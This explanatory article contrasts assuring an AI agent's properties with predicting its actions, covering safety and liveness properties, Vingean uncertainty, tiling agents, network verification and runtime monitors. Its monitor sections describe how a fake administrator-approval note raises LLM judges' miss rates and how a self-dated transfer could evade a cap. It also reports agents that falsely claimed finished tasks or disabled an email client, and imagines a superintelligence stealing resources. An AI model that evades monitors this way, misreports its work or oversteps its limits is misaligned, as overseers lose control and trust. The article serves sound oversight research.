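# Assuring an AI agent's properties versus predicting its actions

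## What is the difference between assuring a property and predicting an action?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as sending messages, running code or moving money. People can want two kinds of knowledge about an agent. Property-level assurance is justified confidence that the agent's conduct will meet some condition in every run, or in all but a stated fraction of runs. Action-level prediction is a forecast of the agent's next action or its exact sequence of actions.

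Suppose a company has an agent buy its office supplies. The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, and it may spend at most $1,000 a day. The finance director wants to know whether the agent will ever breach these limits, while a stationery seller wants to know whom it will pay next, and how much. If every payment has to pass through a program that checks the list and the day's running total, the director can stop worrying about the limits. But the seller can't tell from the program whether an order is coming.

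Some technical standards already include limits of this sort. *Payment Mandate*, part of the Agentic Payment Protocol (AP2) for purchases that AI agents make, defines an "allowed payees" constraint, which holds when the payee appears on a given list. For its "budget" constraint, the verifier adds the requested amount to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate and checks that the total does not exceed the maximum. The sample maximum is $1,000, which applies to all uses of the mandate together rather than to a single day.

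### Traces and properties

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists developed a vocabulary for questions like the director's, with ordinary programs in mind. A trace is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one run. In part of its trace, the purchasing agent might read a $400 invoice from supplier A and pay it, read a $350 invoice from supplier B and pay it, then read a third invoice for $300 and hold it until the next morning, because paying it would have brought the day's total to $1,050.

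A property is a condition that each trace either satisfies or violates, such as "the agent never pays anyone who is not on the list". In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as the set of traces that satisfy it. A program has the property when every trace it can produce is in that set.

The daily cap is a safety property, which means that every violation happens at an identifiable step and cannot be repaired afterwards. If the agent has spent $950 today and pays another $60, that payment is the violation, and spending less over the following week does not undo it. This formal sense of "safety" does not depend on how harmful a violation is, so a cap on paper clips would also qualify. Writers on AI often use the term more loosely. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), for instance, reserves it for rules against entering dangerous states that could cause unacceptable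 harm.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For the purchasing agent, one such property is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The example comes from Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of programs that check an agent's actions before they take effect. However long the accounts department has waited, the confirmation may still come, so no finite stretch of the trace proves a violation. Alpern and Schneider build this into their definition, under which a property is a liveness property when every partial trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

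Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. Under "a confirmation follows every payment within 24 hours", the agent has failed for good once 24 hours pass without a confirmation. Similarly, for computer systems that must not deny their users a resource, Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, counts "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" as a safety property, but not "nobody waits forever".

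Many everyday requirements combine a prohibition with a promise. An example is "The agent will buy a replacement printer, and until then it will pay nobody who is not on the list." Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way into a safety property and a liveness property that together are equivalent to it.

Some things an overseer might care about are not properties, because no single trace satisfies or violates them. One example is the requirement that the agent's choice of supplier reveal nothing about the company's secret plans. Checking this means comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if the plans had been different, and Schneider points out that the comparison needs other possible traces. Requirements on averages over many runs are not properties either. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give "average execution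 time is 3 seconds" as a policy that no monitor of single runs can enforce, because one slow run does not violate it.

### Three things an observer can know

Probabilities are also facts about the agent that no single trace settles, and they need a place of their own. Say that two approved suppliers, A and B, sell the same paper at the same price, and each morning the agent picks between them at random, choosing A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy: a rule that draws each action at random with fixed probabilities. An observer can now know any of three things:

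- a property: the paper order will go to A or to B, and to nobody else;
- the probabilities: A gets the order seven mornings in ten;
- the action actually drawn: this morning it is B.

An observer who knows the exact probabilities can still be poor at predicting a single draw. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on forecasting how well and how safely AI systems will perform, gives the example of a coin with the same odds, 0.7 for heads. It scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability of heads and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so a perfect forecaster would score 0. Someone who knows the odds and forecasts 0.7 every time scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, on average. More data and computing power do not lower this score. Forecasting heads with full certainty every time gives a worse average score of 0.3.

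Language models usually choose their words by sampling, so agents built on them are random in practice. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, note that one can always rewrite a random agent as a deterministic one that receives its randomness as extra bits of input. Someone who has the agent's program and all its inputs, including those bits, can compute its action, but without the bits they can at best work out the probabilities of its possible actions.

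We can learn something about an agent's properties from the probabilities of its actions. If the strategy gives exactly zero probability to paying any supplier off the list, the agent will not pay one. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching its cap on any given day, independently of other days, then about 22% of runs lasting 250 working days will contain a breach. This is still assurance about a property, with a stated fraction of exceptions, though a finance director may not consider it enough.

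### Why foresight settles a property and a property rarely settles an action

Someone who can predict every action in a run exactly, and who has a correct model of what those actions do, can determine whether the run has a given property by checking whether its trace lies in the set. Without the exchange rate, someone who predicts that the agent will make a single payment of €900 today cannot tell whether it will break a $1,000 cap. The payment comes to $990 at $1.10 to the euro, but $1,008 at $1.12. Prediction also covers only the run predicted, so knowing every payment in this year's run proves nothing about a second copy of the agent in another office, whereas an assured property covers both.

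The inference in the other direction, from an assured property to the agent's next action, is much weaker. Given its history so far, the agent might take any action after which it can still satisfy the property, so the property determines the next action only if there is exactly one such action. With twelve approved suppliers, a daily limit of $1,000 and amounts counted in cents, the agent can start the day with any of 1.2 million different payments, or with none. Once it has spent $999, about 1,200 payments remain possible. Once it has spent the full $1,000, waiting until midnight is a forced action, meaning the only one the property still permits, and anybody who knows the rule and the running total can predict it.

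Liveness properties help a forecaster even less. By definition, any partial trace can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property, so the property alone never rules out a next action. For example, "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" allows the agent to do anything in the next minute. Only the safety part of a requirement can rule out actions. A deadline adds such a part, and one drawback is that it can make the agent predictable. If the confirmation is still outstanding in the last minute, an outsider knows that the agent is about to send it.

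In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) call an agent weakly predictable in a situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer rules out decisions only by watching the agent in other situations and assuming that it picks whatever it believes to be best. Bellot and colleagues note that weak predictability is already an important safety guarantee if the excluded decision is the unsafe one, and the overseer does not need to know which of the others the agent will choose.

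Sometimes an observer cannot even rule out an action. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer has complete data on how each works in ordinary patients. The AI then encounters patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they favor opposite treatments. Because there are only two options, ruling one out would be the same as predicting the other, and the observer can do neither.

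Chess shows how someone can be sure of an agent's property without being able to predict its actions. An engine that picks every move from a list of legal moves will never play an illegal one, and a beginner who knows only the rules and this method of picking can be certain of that. The starting position has twenty legal moves, and the beginner may have no idea which one the engine will play. If the engine's king is later in check with only one legal reply, the beginner can predict that move with certainty, even if the engine plays at grandmaster strength.

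People can predict everything an agent will do without being assured that it has a given property. Suppose the purchasing agent follows a fixed schedule of 300 payments in four currencies, and everyone in the office has a copy. They can all say what the agent will do at any hour of the year. The schedule and the exchange rates also determine whether it ever spends more than $1,000 in a day, but nobody knows the answer until somebody converts the amounts and adds them up.

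In that example, the missing work would take an afternoon with a spreadsheet. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent for which that work can be impossible. Their "relay" agent has a two-step script: run program *p* on a given input and, if *p* ever finishes, run program *q*, which is dangerous. Anyone can read the script, but the agent is safe exactly when *p* runs forever, and no general method can decide that for every program and input. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but it is still PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

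The relay is consistent with the claim that full foresight settles every property. A reader of the script lacks full foresight because they don't know whether the second step ever comes. They know the agent's rule of behavior, but they can know the whole rule without knowing its consequences. The result also concerns a checker that must work for all agents of this kind. A proof may be easy for a particular *p*, and the problem never arises for an agent whose only tool is a payment form.

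### Who wants which kind of knowledge

Overseers mostly want assurance about properties, because it lets them stop watching. In an example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a passenger in a self-driving car wants to know whether it will arrive safely and can leave the route to the car. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has one mode in which the user knows the exact action and another in which the user knows only its properties. In the direct mode, the user sees and approves the exact purchase. In the autonomous mode, the user approves a set of constraints and leaves, and the agent assembles a purchase that fits them. A merchant can switch a purchase from autonomous to direct mode by returning an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve that purchase.

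Overseers sometimes insist on seeing the action. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, gives a reason: an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority, for example by switching to a cheaper seller when the company had approved a renewal with a named one. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers reported requiring two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments. The figure covers outgoing payments in general, so it is evidence of how finance departments work, not of special distrust of AI. Similarly, a regulator trying to freeze stolen money needs to know which account the next transfer will reach, and a guarantee that every transfer will stay below some threshold doesn't provide that information.

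Adversaries usually want to predict the agent's next action. A fraudster with a fake invoice, for example, would like to know which bill the agent expects to pay on Thursday, and for how much. But knowing a property of the agent can also be worth money to them, and it is worth more the more it narrows down the next action. A seller who learns that it is the only approved source of toner already knows where the toner order will go, and one who learns the agent's spending limit has a reason to quote just below it. AP2 requires the agent to show each party only the constraints it needs to check the purchase. The specification gives the user's privacy as the reason, but the rule also keeps some of this knowledge from sellers.

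## Can an overseer be sure of the outcome without foreseeing the moves?

In 1997 the IBM program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers knew it would try to win, but they could not predict its move in a given position. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, explains that they gave up this ability by building a superhuman player. If they could have predicted every move, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves.

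Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. The principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, which people can learn to play perfectly. Even in more complicated games, some moves are predictable. For example, a club player can often see that Deep Blue is about to recapture a queen, but will miss some of the moves that make it the stronger player.

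### Sure of the win, unsure of the move

A win is a property of a chess game's trace, and an observer can be confident of it without knowing the moves. As a chess program gets stronger, observers become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

Suppose an observer assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns, and an imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves by drawing from those probabilities. In any given position, the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. The observer should also interpret surprises differently. A move they thought unlikely is probably good for a reason they missed if Deep Blue chose it, but probably bad if RandomBlue drew it.

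An observer with unlimited computing power could work out which moves Deep Blue would choose and how the game would end. Real observers can't, so their confidence that it will win comes from knowing that the program searches ahead for positions that favor it. But they can't use the same knowledge to predict which side will win when Deep Blue plays an identical copy of itself.

### Running a copy

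Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof of the principle. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The argument's weak step is inferring that anyone who can make the same decisions as a program must be as smart as the program. Someone with a copy of the program can run it and read off the decision without being smart. A reader of Arbital's entry raised this objection, noting that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's computations on paper. The entry partly covers this already, because it refers to predicting an algorithm's moves without the aid of a machine. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person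 with a pencil would need more than six years to reproduce the search that another Deep Blue could reproduce in one second.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has made a more careful argument about how hard prediction is. Kosoy treats an optimization algorithm as something that turns computing resources into utility, meaning whatever the agent is trying to get more of. If a forecast is so close to the agent's actual output that acting on it would yield about as much utility, then whoever made the forecast has done about as much optimizing as the agent. They may have used a similar algorithm with similar resources, a worse algorithm with far more resources, or a better algorithm with fewer. Kosoy offers this as a rough law, without claiming to know the right formalism, and exempts problems easy enough for a simple algorithm or a person to solve.

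Suppose an office purchasing agent searches thousands of combinations of suppliers, discounts and delivery dates for the cheapest way to restock. Anyone who can predict its choice has also found the cheapest way to restock, and has done the work of the search in some form. If only two suppliers sell toner and one is cheaper, anyone can predict the choice without effort.

Running a copy fits Kosoy's account, since it uses the same algorithm and the same resources. But matching an agent's computing power may not be much of an obstacle. If the agent spends 50 cents' worth of computing on each order, a fraudster with a copy can afford to predict a great many orders. The fraudster may not have the invoices in the agent's inbox, though, or the random bits the agent uses if it samples its outputs. The developer can log these inputs and replay a past run, but can't replicate a future run before its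 invoices arrive. Whether an agent is predictable therefore depends on the predictor's computing power and information. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accounts for this by measuring unpredictability as the lowest average error that any forecaster of a given type can achieve with a fixed amount of data and computation.

Kosoy's argument also suggests why assurance can take so much less effort than prediction. Knowing that the agent will pay only approved suppliers does not help anyone find the cheapest order, so the argument sets no minimum on the effort needed to know it. Kosoy accordingly hopes for advanced AI with provable safety guarantees while denying that anyone could predict its exact actions. Work in physics that Yampolskiy cites offers a parallel. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells in steps, including some whose exact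 states one can learn only by running them. They found coarser automata that reproduced the large-scale behavior of these programs without tracking the small-scale detail.

### Approving a successor

Vinge's Principle limits how an overseer can approve an agent before it acts, including when the overseer is itself an agent designing its own replacement. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the old agent cannot simply check what the new one would do in every scenario. If it could, it would already know all of its successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter.

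Vingean reflection means reasoning about a system whose exact outputs the reasoner cannot predict. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, such reasoning can mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for all". The old purchasing agent cannot establish that its replacement will pay supplier A $400 on Thursday, but it may be able to establish that in every situation, every payment the replacement makes goes to a payee on the approved list. This property-level assurance covers payments that nobody has thought of yet.

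In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began to study such approvals formally, using what they called tiling agents. These agents approve successors with the same desirable property, so the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The agents they studied rely on proofs. Suppose the replacement makes a payment only after proving it safe. The old agent could try to reason that its replacement uses the same logic, that this logic proves only true statements, and that the replacement's payments will therefore be safe.

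The problem is the claim that the logic proves only true statements. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a sufficiently powerful formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. An agent that could prove this conditional for every P could therefore prove anything, including that it is safe to pay a fraudster. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle.

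*Working through a small tiling result*, a post on an AI alignment forum, reduces the obstacle to a toy problem. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate. In the first design, the program accepts a successor if it can prove that every chain starting there will do so, but it cannot accept even an exact copy of itself. In the second design, a good successor is one that takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that are provably good in the same sense. The program no longer has to prove in advance that all future proofs are sound. It only has to show that each new successor will come with a proof, so it can accept its copy. It still rejects some harmless programs, and the post calls the method brittle.

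One reader of the post proposed settling for probabilities. For instance, if the chance that generation *n* goes wrong is at most 1% divided by 2ⁿ, the chance that any generation goes wrong is at most 1%. The author replied that this would require a reason to trust the probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out a design for self-improving AI, also replaces full certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

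These results are far from applying to working agents. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), they cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as looking for an option above some threshold instead of the best one. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the work, acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs.

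The obstacle also matters less when the rule is narrow and the overseer does not have to trust the agent's reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein think existing verification techniques could ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They see a very different problem in verifying an AI general that runs an entire war and can invent strategies. A purchasing agent with a payee list is much more like the drone than the general.

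### Reaching the goal without keeping to the rules

Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win because it searched for winning positions, and they were confident it would not cheat because it could choose only legal moves. An agent that works outside a board game has no such restriction unless somebody builds one, and its competence is no substitute. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that cures cancer by stealing resources, destroying the biosphere to make room for robotic laboratories and kidnapping test subjects. An overseer could correctly predict that this system would cure cancer without foreseeing the harm it would do along the way.

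In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported a case in which a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

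An agent's competence can even be a reason to be less confident that it will keep to a rule. If the cheapest way to restock the office involves tricking a supplier, a strong purchasing agent is more likely to think of it than a weak one. If a strong agent makes a surprising payment, the overseer can infer that the payment probably serves the agent's goal, as with a surprising move by Deep Blue, but this is no evidence that the payment was allowed.

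Confidence in the outcome also depends on knowing the goal. Someone who did not know whether Deep Blue was trying to win or lose could infer from its strength that it would very likely succeed, but not which result to expect. An observer who does not know the goal may still learn something about the means. In an example from Arbital, an engineer could recognize superconducting cables in a giant alien machine as a good way to move electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein expect most goals to give a very capable agent reasons to acquire resources, because more resources help achieve nearly any goal. An overseer could therefore predict something about the agent's conduct, but the prediction would not be reassuring.

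The assumption of competence also fails for many current agents. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how AI agents go wrong, describes one that faced a conflict over keeping information confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. Other agents reported that they had completed requests when they had not.

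### What past behavior reveals

An overseer who knows neither an agent's plans nor its design can still learn from the record of its past decisions. Bellot and colleagues worked out how much that record reveals about what the agent will do in a new situation. Their overseer assumes that the agent picks the decision it believes is best, estimating the value of each on a scale from 0 to 1 with an internal model that the overseer cannot see. The overseer knows how each decision turned out in the old environment and assumes that the agent's beliefs about those results are correct. When the environment changes, the overseer can rule out a decision only if a single alternative beats it under every internal model that fits the old data.

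In the medical example, the observer could not predict which of the two treatments, X or Y, the agent would prescribe. Before the second drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at one level, 40% of patients had that level naturally. X worked for all of them and Y for half. These results favor X, but they do not show how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure altered. If the agent believes that Y would work for all of that 60% and X for none, it expects X to succeed in 40% of all patients and Y in 80%, so it prescribes Y.

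With two treatments that either work or fail, the observer can rule out Y exactly when the following inequality holds:

P(level occurs naturally and X works) + P(level occurs naturally and Y fails) > 1

The first probability is for patients on X and the second for patients on Y. In the example they add up to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out Y. If the level had occurred naturally in 90% of patients, with the same success rates among them, the sum would have been 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would not prescribe Y. The sum reaches 1 when the level occurs in two thirds of patients. So the record is more useful the more common the new situation was in the old environment. The inequality is also exact, because when it fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct a model that fits all the data and in which the agent prescribes Y.

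Data from several environments can narrow down which decisions the agent might make. But if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed, and the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is.

The calculation also assumes that the observer measures the same payoff that the agent pursues. Bellot and colleagues relax this by letting the medical AI have its own standard of health, which agrees with the measured marker at least 90% of the time when the marker shows a patient to be well. The observer can then guarantee only that X trails Y by no more than 0.64, compared with 0.4 under the least favorable model in the original example. With no known link between the marker and the AI's standard, the bound rises to 1, the largest gap possible, and the record provides no guidance.

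Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred even in familiar situations. For example, an overseer might ask whether the agent believes its decision would have worked equally well if the patient had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues proved that any record fits both an agent that believes this and one that believes something very different. Beliefs about harm are easier to infer. The researchers derived upper and lower limits on how much harm an agent expects a decision to do compared with a default.

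All these limits apply to an observer who can only watch. Someone with a copy of the medical AI could give it the files of patients who take the second drug and see what it prescribes. This would settle how it treats those cases, but the next change in the environment would require another test.

### Forecasting success case by case

If an overseer has plenty of past cases, and new ones resemble them, a less demanding option is to forecast whether a system will succeed and stay safe in each case, without forecasting everything it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes this approach and argues that, for many AI systems, full verification is no longer feasible and an average success rate is not informative enough.

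It illustrates the second point with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. All six average 62.5% performance, but they fail in different situations. A's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is, and B's on how foggy it is. Predicting C's or D's performance requires knowing both. No simple formula based on road and weather can predict E's or F's. All else being equal, a passenger should prefer A or B, because the passenger can tell beforehand which journeys to avoid.

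The squared-error score from the biased-coin example also measures this advantage. Suppose each journey either succeeds or fails. Forecasting a 62.5% chance of success every time gives an average score of about 0.23. If winding roads account for all of A's failures, someone who knows the route can lower this to 0, even though A is no better a driver than F.

The forecaster can be a separate program, trained on past cases with a record of whether each went well. It needs information about the case, but not about how the system will handle it. For example, a company might ask a language model for a marketing speech that will surprise its audience. The forecaster would predict whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy, without having to predict the wording. An operator can use such forecasts to map out what *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*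 calls a validity envelope, meaning the conditions under which the system should work, and refuse to use it elsewhere. The operator also has to weigh predictability against performance, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

Forecasts like these can give an overseer assurance with a stated fraction of exceptions, but they are weakest for rare and serious violations. If an agent breaches its spending cap in one run out of a thousand, 5,000 recorded runs will contain only about five breaches, which is very little to learn from. The records may also be wrong. A forecaster trained on what the agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported about their own work would have learned to predict claims of success. Fraudsters can also look for cases that the forecaster gets wrong. For a rule as simple as a spending cap, a program that checks every payment avoids these problems.

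## Which properties can be guaranteed for an AI agent, and how?

A company can guarantee its purchasing agent's spending cap by checking every payment before any money moves. It could also try to prevent bad payments earlier, either by proving that the agent's neural network never proposes one or by having the agent write out a plan and proving the plan correct before the agent acts on it. For agents built on language models, almost all the guarantees available in 2026 come from checking plans and actions rather than from proofs about the network.

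### Proving something about the network

A neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, called parameters, so a statement about its outputs is a mathematical claim that someone can try to prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between programs that attempt such proofs. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit. For an image classifier, the input condition might let every pixel of one photograph change slightly, and the output condition might require the label to stay the same. The program must prove that the label stays the same for every permitted image or find a permitted image for which it changes.

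The winning program, α,β-CROWN, first calculates upper and lower bounds on what each layer of the network can output. If the worst case within those bounds satisfies the output condition, the proof is done. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the program splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each, but the number of cases can grow very quickly. Verifying a network is NP-hard, as Koohestani (2025) notes in *AgentGuard*, so no known method is fast on every instance.

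The method works well on small networks with a few meaningful inputs. One set of contest problems covers 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs describing the aircraft's positions and movements. When researchers first tried to verify ten properties of these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per problem. Other problems involve checking whether a database network's errors stay within a bound, or whether a network always gives a larger output for a larger input.

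The networks in the contest range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and some of the verification problems for it allow only one pixel to change. The contest also includes two small vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Their makers cut them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are so hard to verify. At that size, they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

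The contest's closest problems to language are a set called safeNLP. A language model first turns a sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. The verifier draws a box around the lists for many rewordings of the sentence and tries to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. A successful proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers, and it guarantees nothing about rewordings whose lists fall outside the box.

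The proofs have weak points too. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so in cases very close to the boundary the actual result can differ from the proven one. Verifiers can also have bugs, and the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Still, the field is moving quickly. The AI coding tool Claude Code largely built vibecheck, the program that came second, over two months.

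None of this comes close to proving that a language model will pay only approved suppliers. Language models have billions of parameters, and Koohestani considers exhaustive verification infeasible at that scale. The claim is also hard to state, and faster verifiers would not change that. To make a payment, the agent runs the network hundreds or thousands of times, once for each fragment of text, with random draws between runs and new invoices arriving from outside. The input condition would have to cover every inbox the agent might read.

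A program placed between the model and the bank avoids both difficulties. It reads the payee and amount of each proposed payment and does not depend on how the model chose them. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model is confused, a fraudster manipulates it, or the company replaces it with a newer one.

### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor is a program that checks each proposed action against a specification, the written or formal statement of the properties the agent must satisfy, and blocks violations before they take effect. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only block can enforce only safety properties. At each step, the monitor can use only the trace so far and the proposed action. If a property is not a safety property, some run violates it without the violation becoming certain at any step. The monitor has no basis for blocking any step of that run,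 because the run could still satisfy the property.

In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can hold actions back and release them later. This lets them enforce some liveness properties, such as "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". The edit automaton queues each payment and releases it only when the agent confirms it, so an unconfirmed payment is never made.

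Ray asks what a monitor can enforce if it must decide on each action at once and cannot undo the action afterwards. The example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three policies:

- it never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list;
- its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a cap on any day;
- once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

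Ray requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that it lets no violation through, whatever the agent proposes. The monitor must also be transparent, meaning that it never interferes with an agent that is following the policy. Without the transparency requirement, the problem would be trivial, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound.

Ray's theorem covers monitors that get correct yes-or-no answers to any factual questions in the policy. Such a monitor can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the monitor has the kind of memory needed to recognize the first violation. Half of the proof constructs the monitor, which follows the trace and refuses any action that would complete a violation. The other half shows that the conditions are necessary. If the policy is not a safety property, there is some forbidden run that could still become a permitted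 run after any step. A transparent monitor must therefore allow every step, and so it allows the whole forbidden run.

When an agent proposes a payment under the payment-and-confirmation rule, a transparent monitor must allow it if the agent is going to confirm it later. But if the agent never confirms it, the money has already gone and the monitor was not sound. Ray shows that the monitor can't solve this problem by replacing the payment with another action or by deciding at random. An edit automaton avoids the problem only because it can delay the payment.

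A company can replace this rule with a similar safety property, such as "no payment before its confirmation" or "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The second limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment at a time. Adding a 24-hour deadline to the original rule also makes it a safety property, but this helps less because the violation happens when time runs out, which a monitor cannot prevent. Ray's theorem excludes such cases by counting only the agent's own actions, so doing nothing never breaks a policy. Basin and colleagues, whom Ray cites, had already distinguished events that a monitor can control from events that it can only observe in 2013.

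### A daily cap, step by step

To enforce the cap on transfers, Ray's monitor keeps a separate counter for each combination of recipient and day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer, the monitor looks up the counter for that recipient and day and adds the proposed amount. If the sum is at most the cap, the monitor lets the transfer through and stores the new total. If the sum is above the cap, it blocks the transfer and leaves the counter alone, because no money has moved. With a cap of $1,000, the first hours of a run might look like this:

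| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Sum to check | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to A | $0 | $400 | allow | $400 |
| $550 to A | $400 | $950 | allow | $950 |
| $60 to A | $950 | $1,010 | block | $950 |
| $300 to B | $0 | $300 | allow | $300 |
| $50 to A | $950 | $1,000 | allow | $1,000 |

The agent can pay A again the next morning, because a new counter starts with each date. The date must come from a clock the agent cannot influence. Otherwise the agent could label a transfer with tomorrow's date and get a new allowance.

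This rule allows more spending than the finance director's limit of $1,000 a day in total. An agent with twelve approved suppliers could spend $12,000 by sending each of them $1,000, without breaking the rule. The monitor needs only one counter per day to enforce a limit on the total, and it can run both checks on every transfer.

The other exact policy in Ray's example, the rule about revoked access, is even simpler because the monitor only needs to remember whether the user has revoked access.

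People who write such rules may also want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since a typo might prevent it. For caps and quotas whose counters only go up, a program can always work this out, although it may take a long time. If a rule set uses two counters that can also go down and be tested for zero, no program can answer the question in every case. Ray proves this by reducing the halting problem to this question. The monitor can still enforce such rules, because it only has to process one action at a time.

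### When a rule needs a judgment

Ray's first policy is also a safety property, because an email with personal data violates it at the moment it is sent to the wrong person. But the monitor has to determine whether the email contains personal data, which a counter can't do. For example, it may have to determine whether "the tall man from accounts who is off sick" identifies a person. In practice, another language model usually makes this judgment, and it makes mistakes.

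A judge of this kind gives each proposed action a risk score, and the monitor blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. The monitor can let a violation through (a miss) or stop an allowed action (a false block). Raising the threshold produces fewer false blocks but more misses.

The information available to the judge limits how good the trade-off can be. For any tolerated rate of misses, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, describes the rule that achieves it. The rule blocks the actions whose visible features are most common among violations relative to permitted actions. Ray points out that no combination of judges or extra software can do better with the same information. Improving on this limit requires giving the judge more information, such as the earlier conversation or the source of a request.

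The source of an instruction matters because the same transfer can be legitimate when the user asks for it and fraudulent when the instruction comes from a web page. Ray tested whether models make this distinction, using 123 pairs of cases in which the action and text were identical and only the source of the instruction differed. A judge that ignored the source would rank the unauthorized case as riskier half the time. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56% of pairs, and one with 7 billion did so in 97%.

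In a larger test, 23 judges scored 97 legitimate tasks and 35 malicious goals. Ray set each judge's threshold using half of the examples and measured its errors on the other half. When the target was to miss at most 10% of violations, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. When the target was 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything, because half of the data contained only about 17 violations, too few to guarantee a miss rate below about one in 18. The judges received only short instructions, without the surrounding conversation, so these results are better evidence of the trade-off between missing violations and blocking legitimate tasks than of how a deployed monitor would perform.

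The chance of at least one miss also grows if the agent keeps trying. A judge that misses 1% of violations, with independent errors, has about an 18% chance of missing at least one of 20. An attacker can raise the miss rate as well. Ray added a short note to the malicious goals saying that an administrator had already approved them, and the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges tested rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Such notes don't affect the daily cap, because the monitor only adds up amounts.

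### What happens after a block

After a monitor blocks an agent's proposed action, the agent may propose another, which could be better or worse. Ray constructs two imaginary agents that behave identically until they are blocked. After a block, one gives up safely, while the other may attempt a new violation. Recordings made without a monitor would look the same for both agents, so they could not show how much blocking each would need. Measuring that requires running the agents with the monitor on.

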